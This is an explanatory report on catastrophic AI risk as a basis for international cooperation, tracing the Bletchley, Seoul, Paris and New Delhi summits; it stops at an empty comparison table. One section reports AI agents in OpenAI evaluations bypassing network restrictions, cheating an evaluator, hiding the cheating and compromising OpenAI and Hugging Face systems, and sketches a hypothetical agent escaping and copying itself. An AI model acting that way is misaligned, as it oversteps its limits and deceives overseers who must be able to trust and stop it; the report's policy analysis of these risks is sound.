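# Catastrophic risk as a basis for international cooperation on frontier AI

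## What do governments mean by catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

International cooperation on frontier AI is the work governments do together on the most capable general-purpose AI models. It includes summits, joint declarations, a United Nations scientific panel, and talks between the United States and China. It took its present form in November 2023, when representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. A main reason they gave for meeting was that the newest models might help people cause mass harm or might escape human control, and that no state could deal with these dangers alone. Summits followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Over those years governments focused less on these dangers and more on other subjects, chiefly economic ones, until a run of incidents in the summer of 2026 renewed their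 concern. Whether fear of catastrophe can sustain this cooperation depends partly on what governments mean by "catastrophe", and their own texts leave much of that unclear.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic harm

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed to define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering medical questions and planning experiments. The definition also includes some narrow systems, built for a single kind of task, if their capabilities could cause harm.

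This is a relative definition. The most advanced model of 2023 fell behind the frontier long ago, and the text gives regulators no way to work out where the frontier is now. A fixed amount of training compute (the calculation used to build a model) would at least be measurable, but experts who have returned to the question still prefer to define the frontier by capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with one co-lead in Beijing and one in Cambridge, sets no compute threshold either. It does widen the term to cover AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. That is a real change from 2023, since an agent can act by itself, while a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answer.

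"Catastrophic" is vaguer still. The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" but did not say how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic. The World Internet Conference group is more specific, describing consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. In most of these texts, "catastrophic" can be read as harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems, up to human extinction. "Existential" risk is narrower. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

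In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United Nations' new expert body, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's examples of malicious use range from biotechnology to fraud and financial manipulation. Because "catastrophic" is used loosely, two governments can endorse this warning while one is thinking of an engineered plague and the other of widespread scams.

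### Catastrophic misuse

The "deliberate" half of the Bletchley phrase refers to catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm on this scale on purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describes how a model could help someone with no laboratory training make a pathogen. It could organize scattered information, simplify technical procedures and work out why an experiment had failed. Help with failed experiments is the most worrying of these, because people normally learn to diagnose them only through years of lab work. In one test that the review cites, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

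The attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and hands-on skill, and some experts think these barriers remain high. The evidence on how much models help is mixed. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had a model and people who had only the internet. A more recent trial found that a model helped substantially, though on harmless stand-in tasks. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

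### Loss of control

The "unintentional" half covers AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. For example, a company might give an AI agent a hacking exercise on a closed network. The agent could find that it would score better by breaking out, do so, and hide the evidence. It could then copy itself onto rented computers in several countries, and by the time anyone noticed, no single operator could switch it off.

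The first part of that story resembles real events. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The second part, in which copies spread beyond anyone's reach, remains hypothetical.

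How near the real case came to loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations press release for the UN panel's brief, defines it more broadly, as a situation in which humans cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A system that people eventually stop, after several safeguards have failed, could plausibly meet the UN definition but would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition.

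Both groups look for the same three conditions: a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely the severe form is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The UN panel gives no probability, and adds that uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

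### Why the danger crosses borders

The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". In a case of misuse, the attacker, the model's developer and the victims may all be in different countries. If the misuse caused an epidemic, travellers would spread it across borders. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model offline, where neither the developer nor any government can monitor its use.

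Loss of control crosses borders because AI agents work over international networks. The UN panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. A government that relies only on failures at home will therefore learn slowly.

None of this proves that cooperation has to include many countries. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. One could conclude that these two governments could address the global harm on their own. Most other states are exposed to the risk but can't inspect the systems that create it, so they have a strong reason to want a say but little leverage to get one.

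### Declarations, company commitments, treaties and institutions

When governments do act together, the result can take several legal forms, and much confusion about "AI agreements" comes from mixing them up.

A declaration is a text that states adopt jointly without taking on legal duties. At Bletchley the signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, but a government that later stopped cooperating would have broken no law. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is the same type of text. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, and that its new schemes are voluntary and non-binding. It is easier to get that many endorsements when signing commits a government to little.

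A voluntary company commitment is a firm's public promise about its own conduct. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Anthropic, for example, ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. The company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise both, although a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law. Statements sometimes include both governments and firms. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the Bletchley summit, records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on testing. China had joined the summit's main declaration but was not among these countries.

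A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, and it can even affect how scientists do research. Bengio and colleagues explain that scientists who want to measure whether AI helps people make weapons often test harmless substitutes, because a realistic trial might violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the review, did not expect the New Delhi summit to produce anything as binding as a treaty. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that coordination "can be informal" and that summits help it along.

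The UN panel is a standing institution, meaning that it has its own mandate and staff and continues to work between meetings. The General Assembly established it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They publish annual reports and shorter briefs on AI outside the military domain. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for climate science. The UN panel cannot inspect laboratories or prescribe policy, but no UN organ reviews or approves its findings. Its experts could publish on the OpenAI incident about two months after it ended, without waiting for a summit.

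### Where governments talk

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Countries that the host invites: 28 and the EU at Bletchley; 88 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text | Non-binding declarations, with company pledges alongside |
| United Nations | All 193 member states | Non-binding General Assembly resolutions; new bodies such as the scientific panel; a treaty, if states choose to negotiate one |
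| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Joint statements and voluntary codes |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding declarations and principles, normally by consensus |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Whatever both accept, from a shared statement to a binding agreement; it commits nobody else |

The UN also runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN members. A UN transcript lists the first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The G7 is the only group in the table without China.

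The G20 works by consensus more from habit than by rule. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* describes how leaders in Johannesburg adopted a text in November 2025 although Washington boycotted the summit and objected to the language. Members of a forum can also agree to limit new institutions. Before a ministerial meeting in September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The ministers then endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that asks countries to avoid creating such bodies.

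Talks between Washington and Beijing are timed around the two leaders' schedules. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources* (Patrick, 2026) describes plans for the two presidents to meet around the G20 summit in December 2026, weeks after the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China.

### Salience and framing

Political salience is the weight an issue carries relative to everything else governments and voters have to deal with at the time. A war or recession can reduce an issue's salience even if the danger hasn't shrunk. Framing is the choice to present an issue as one kind of problem rather than another, such as a danger, a market or a question of fairness. Securitisation, the most drastic kind of framing, means persuading an audience that survival is at stake and that this justifies exceptional measures.

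The G20 ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, shows that governments can give AI great prominence without agreeing that it is a threat. AI was the main subject, but the American hosts treated it as a matter of growth. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credits the agreement to "innovation as a driver of growth". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, as Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen also favoured innovation, but she spoke of new threats. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), she pointed to a recent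 wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Governments that see AI as a source of growth have reason to clear obstacles to it, while those that see it as a threat must decide who should watch it.

### Four signs of sustained attention

Speeches are a poor guide to whether governments are still attending to catastrophic risk, because a minister can voice alarm without committing the government to anything. Four other indicators are easier to observe.

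1. **The danger is named in agreed texts.** The Bletchley signatories wrote of misuse, "issues of control" and catastrophic harm. A phrase such as "potential security aspects", which Business Standard quotes from the New Delhi declaration, is too general to count.

2. **Meetings recur.** At Bletchley governments promised to meet again in 2024, and they did. This sign needs reading together with the first, since a series of meetings can continue after its original subject has dropped off the agenda.

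3. **Staff and money are committed.** Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides most of the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues' review. The UN's digital office coordinates another for the scientific panel. Budgets and posts tend to outlast a news cycle, and cutting them takes a decision that somebody has to defend.

4. **Obligations can be checked.** Verification means that one party can find out whether another is keeping its word. The World Internet Conference group wants countries to coordinate it, so that others can check and compare safety commitments and track them over time.

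The fourth sign is the most demanding, and there is little groundwork for it. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are roughly the minimum a government would need before it could tell others what had gone wrong.

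## Did fear of catastrophe produce the Bletchley and Seoul agreements?

In March 2023 the British government called it "premature" to take specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). It took this position although ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Eight months later the same government persuaded 27 other countries and the European Union to join it in warning of catastrophic harm.

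In between, scientists and company heads had said publicly that AI might end in disaster. They deserve part of the credit for the change, but the order of events fits that explanation less neatly than it first appears, and several other motives also contributed.

### The warnings of spring 2023

The first warning came on 22 March 2023 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies couldn't agree on one quickly. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000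 people have signed, including Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who soon afterwards went to work for the government.

No government imposed the pause. A much shorter statement followed on 30 May, a single sentence that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the notable signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence contained no remedy, so company heads could sign it without promising to change anything they were doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ran under a headline that asked whether the warning was a marketing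 ploy.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already heard much the same thing in private. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he met the three company heads on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and that they discussed risks including "existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues, relying on later press reports, write that the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

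Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI on 7 June 2023. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited experts who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also praised Britain's AI industry, which employed 50,000 people, and presented leaving the EU as a chance to act faster than others.

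### What the Bletchley signatories agreed

The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published on 1 November 2023, uses the word "catastrophic" once and never uses "extinction". The signatories begin with the benefits of AI for health, education and food security, then turn to issues such as privacy, bias and fairness, all of which they call "critically important". They discuss frontier AI after that, and warn of misuse and loss of control. They attribute both dangers partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A delegation that cared mainly about development or discrimination could sign this text as comfortably as one that feared engineered pandemics.

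The declaration's undertakings are modest. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies" that could differ with national circumstances, and to support a research network on frontier safety. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. On frontier risks, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each government decide whether to act. The declaration does not pause development, require licences or limit what companies may build.

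The Bletchley Declaration's list of signatories was a striking achievement. The United States and China both signed, along with India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first time that all the leading AI nations had made a joint commitment on global AI risk. Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party had opposed inviting China. His team didn't know whether China would accept, but thought an agreement without it would mean far less.

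Some participants wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that companies' voluntary promises should eventually become law, and that governments might presume a new model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Participants left these ideas for later summits. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that participating countries would develop their own capacity to evaluate models, "depending on their circumstances", and that the companies would let independent testers examine their next models.

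China's absence from that plan is weak evidence of Beijing's preferences. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial session, not to the leaders' meeting.

### The complaint about present harms

The organisers had decided in advance to concentrate on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Three of the four opening roundtables in the UK government's published programme dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered all other risks, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality.

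Critics thought this focus suited the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports the argument that talk of "frontier" models let developers delay regulation and keep their existing products exempt from it. In July, after OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, dismissed "frontier" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation. Two months later, the British government put "frontier" in the name of its AI taskforce.

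The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), says the summit's focus was chosen "not to minimise the wider societal risks" such as misinformation, bias and mass automation. It says that international bodies such as the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Council of Europe were already working on those risks, and that national governments could deal with them at home. It argues that a summit of about 100 people should add to that work instead of repeating it.

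This division of labour is reasonable if the other half of the work gets done. In Britain that was doubtful, because the domestic process the organisers cited was the March white paper, which relied on existing regulators. Lord Clement-Jones, chair of the House of Lords committee on AI, predicted that it would amount to "toothless exhortation". At the summit, delegates disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted present harms tackled as urgently as frontier risks.

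Sunak's team kept to loss of control even though it was speculative and invited this complaint, which suggests they took the danger seriously. A host who only wanted a successful summit could have chosen an easier subject. But loss of control also gave their summit a subject that no rival meeting had claimed.

### Four texts at Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts and a set of company promises, which different groups agreed to. All three government texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

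| Text | Who agreed to it | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same eleven | Build a network for the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk |

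The word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three government texts from Seoul. The ministers wrote of "severe" risks instead, but they described the danger far more precisely than governments had at Bletchley. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. A model that could evade human oversight might also pose such a risk, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

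Governments then turned to thresholds, the points at which a model's risk becomes severe unless somebody adds adequate safeguards. For example, a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent would be over the threshold until its developer added protections that reliably prevented this. Thresholds would give governments something to test for, which the Bletchley wording did not.

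But the ministers did not set any thresholds. They planned to identify them with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) describes this as 27 nations committing to joint work on severe risks, which is accurate but makes the step sound larger than it was.

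China attended the ministerial talks in person but, The Independent reported, did not sign the ministerial statement. Ritchie and colleagues write that it refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration, but that was the leaders' text, and according to CSIS, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting. The ministerial statement is therefore the only text it clearly declined. Its reasons are harder to establish. The ministers planned to share evaluation data and testing methods among safety institutes, which may have been more than Beijing wanted. But India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accepted the same text, so support was not limited to America's treaty allies. Brazil and Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand did.

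The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was one of the 16 firms that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and two firms from the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text as archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, commits each company to assess its frontier models' risks, set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

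The companies' promise to halt dangerous models is the strongest in any of the Bletchley or Seoul texts. Like other voluntary commitments, though, it left each company to set, judge and revise its own thresholds. The company would take advice from its home government "as appropriate" and explain any later changes in public. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the promise but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

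The Seoul commitments asked little new of the leading developers. Seven companies had published safety policies just before Bletchley, after the British government released its own account of good practice. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The new part was that other firms, including a Chinese one, accepted the same model. By February 2025 the UK government had added more organisations to the list.

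### How much did fear explain?

The best evidence for the role of fear comes from comparing March and June 2023. Sunak wanted growth and a role for Britain outside the EU in both months. ChatGPT already had 100 million users when ministers published the white paper in March, so its novelty cannot by itself explain the change in policy by June, though it had surely made ministers more receptive. The pause letter came out at about the same time as the white paper. The new factors by June were the extinction statement and a private conversation between Sunak and three of its signatories.

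Sunak's choices after June support the same conclusion. In the spring his government had created a taskforce with £100 million to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI. By the autumn its main purpose was safety and its head was Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter and written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race".

The open letters did not necessarily cause the summit. The company heads raised the idea with Sunak in the same month that they signed the extinction statement, possibly before it was public. The statement and the summit look more like two results of the same lobbying than like cause and effect. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the poll does not show how much weight they gave AI compared with inflation or war. The fear that mattered in 2023 was probably that of a fairly small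 group with access to the prime minister.

The motive may have been national security rather than fear of extinction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that national security concerns drove the new rules on frontier AI, above all the worry that models would help malicious actors build cyberweapons or even biological weapons. The papers that British officials released before the summit fit this reading. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes one that drew on intelligence assessments and concluded that generative AI would make attackers more capable. Another, a discussion paper (UK government, 2023), covered loss of control as well as misuse but carried a note that it did not represent government policy. Officials seem to have been willing to discuss the more speculative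 danger of loss of control without taking an official position on it.

The invitation to China is also some evidence that fear played a part. In June the government had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", but by November Sunak had accepted a fight within his own party to include Beijing. If the danger crosses borders, the second-largest AI power has to take part, whatever its relations with Britain. But a declaration signed by both superpowers was also a bigger achievement for Sunak, so ambition explains the invitation nearly as well as fear does.

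The British government was open about its ambition to lead on AI. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Five days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak was making the same pitch to the technology industry. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented his trip to Washington as part of a difficult effort to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers listed among the summit's results that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

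Ambition explains why the summit took place in Britain, but it does less to explain why a summit took place at all. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. Britain had every reason to want a role then too, but the summit did not happen. Ambition also doesn't explain why 27 other governments signed the declaration, since they had no interest in improving Sunak's reputation. The declaration mentions neither the regulator nor the research centre he had hoped for.

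Competition over rules explains the wording of the Bletchley agreement better than it explains why the meeting took place. In June 2023 the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft AI Act. President Biden released an executive order to coincide with the summit, requiring American developers to report training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any then in existence. The G7 had just agreed its own code of conduct. Each of these powers came to Bletchley with its own scheme to protect, which would explain the careful phrases about "respective" policies and national circumstances. The American order complicates the story, because the government imposed binding requirements out of much the same fear, but did so at home, where it controlled the rules.

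Signing a non-binding text required almost nothing of governments, which is probably the strongest rival explanation for why so many signed. They did not have to spend money or open a laboratory to inspectors, and they could point to the passages on development at home. The number of countries fell from 28 to ten when the subject turned to testing models, although the hosts' choice of guests explains some of that drop.

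Sunak's conduct supports this view, since any fear he had of catastrophe did not lead him to legislate. Days before the summit he said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework" on safety, but in the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, said it was not good enough to warn of risks that could end the country's way of life and then take no action.

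Vague declarations are easy to sign, but that cannot explain why governments chose catastrophic risk as the subject. They could have signed one on any AI theme, and had already signed some. The OECD's 2019 principles cover fairness, transparency and accountability as well as safety, and they did not need fear of catastrophe to win support. CSIS describes Bletchley as a distinct shift away from this older focus on "AI ethics". It is hard to see how loss of control could have reached the top of an intergovernmental agenda within a year of ChatGPT's release unless influential people were worried about it.

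The Seoul summit, by contrast, took place largely because Bletchley had. By 9 November 2023 South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months, and France had agreed to host the next full summit. The idea of capability thresholds was already among the proposals that delegates at Bletchley put off. Seoul drew fewer attendees and less news coverage, and the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, which some critics thought diluted the focus that had made the series distinctive. Yet the officials at Seoul described the risks they feared more precisely than those at Bletchley had.

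Some of those who signed at Seoul don't appear to have shared the fear. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement a year earlier, and when the company joined the Seoul commitments, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, promoted open-source models. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said he was encouraged that the industry was increasingly concerned with misinformation, data security and bias, and advised putting most effort into the risks "most likely to create problems".

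## How did catastrophic risk lose its place at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

Ministers at Seoul wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready by the next summit, in France. That summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its final statement contained nothing about thresholds, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. A year later in New Delhi, governments adopted a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

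Catastrophic risk had already lost much of its place before Donald Trump took office, so his administration cannot be the whole explanation, although his vice-president mocked the subject in Paris.

### Paris, February 2025

The first meeting in the series was the AI Safety Summit and the third was the AI Action Summit. The new name was in use almost six months before Trump's election, since the leaders' declaration from Seoul in May 2024, reproduced by the Australian government, already refers to the coming "AI Action Summit" in France. President Emmanuel Macron built the event around innovation, investment, the environment and wider access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. India co-hosted the summit.

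The final statement of the Paris summit listed six priorities (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The first was to reduce digital divides. The second was to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with "safe" fifth among seven adjectives. The rest covered innovation, jobs, sustainability and international governance. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and agreed on a network of observatories to study its effects on work.

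The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. But the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning mainly false or misleading content. They did not mention the scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which ministers at Seoul had wanted to see in final form before Paris. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel, which in July 2026 warned of catastrophic outcomes, so the Paris text did more for the subject of catastrophic risk than its wording suggests.

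JD Vance, the American vice-president, said on the second day that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and protect the companies already ahead. When a dominant firm asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask who benefits. He complained about European internet and privacy law, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.

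Vance did warn that authoritarian states could use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and that large companies could use it to censor people. He did not discuss engineered pathogens or systems that escape control. Like the critics of Bletchley, he was suspicious of the big developers, but he thought talk of frontier risk helped them get regulation that suited them, whereas the critics thought it helped them avoid regulation.

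Neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. The US government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. According to the Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, the Americans had reportedly objected to wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI".

The British government gave nearly the opposite reasons for not signing. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that July that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’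 concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Britain's stated objection was that the drafters had cut too much about the danger, but what Britain did a year later makes that harder to believe.

### New Delhi, February 2026

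India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven pillars, or "chakras": human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, AI in science, the democratisation of AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The declaration of 19 February pairs the pillars with voluntary schemes (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources, and the Global AI Impact Commons is a platform that helps countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. Other schemes include a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers and a playbook on resilient infrastructure.

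The governments that endorsed the text mostly "take note" of these schemes, which in diplomacy means acknowledging them without committing to them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text.

The New Delhi pillar on secure and trusted AI comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In it, governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This closely resembles a line from Bletchley, where governments had affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks" and of ways to address them, but the New Delhi wording refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "important" instead of "especially urgent". The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", while those in New Delhi wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust".

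The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so nobody removed catastrophic risk at the last minute.

The summit also produced separate voluntary commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one on testing AI across languages and cultures, in which organisations and governments would develop shared datasets and benchmarks. Such a test might check whether a medical chatbot answers as well in Marathi as in English. This work is useful. Ministers at Seoul had asked for testing methods that took account of linguistic diversity, but they had also wanted to know whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon.

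Reports of how many endorsed the declaration differ mainly because governments kept joining. India announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gave 89 on 23 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Indian foreign ministry's own undated list has 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

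The United States also signed the New Delhi declaration, most likely because of its text, although India's diplomacy probably helped. The declaration omits the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", which Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris, as well as the Paris passages on gender equality, market concentration and international governance. It instead includes respect for national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". Vance had asked in Paris for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and an American official could sign this declaration without giving up any of the positions in his speech.

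Britain also signed the New Delhi text. It had refused the Paris statement for being vague on governance and avoiding hard security questions, but this text had less on both. Either Britain's priorities had changed within a year or it had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

### The four texts compared

The counts below cover the body of each official text, excluding titles and lists of countries. They include "risks" and "risk-based" but not "safe". For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement because it had more signatories than the leaders' declaration and dealt with frontier risk in more detail.

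| Text | Catastrophe, misuse or loss of control? | "Safety" / "risk" | Endorsed by | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
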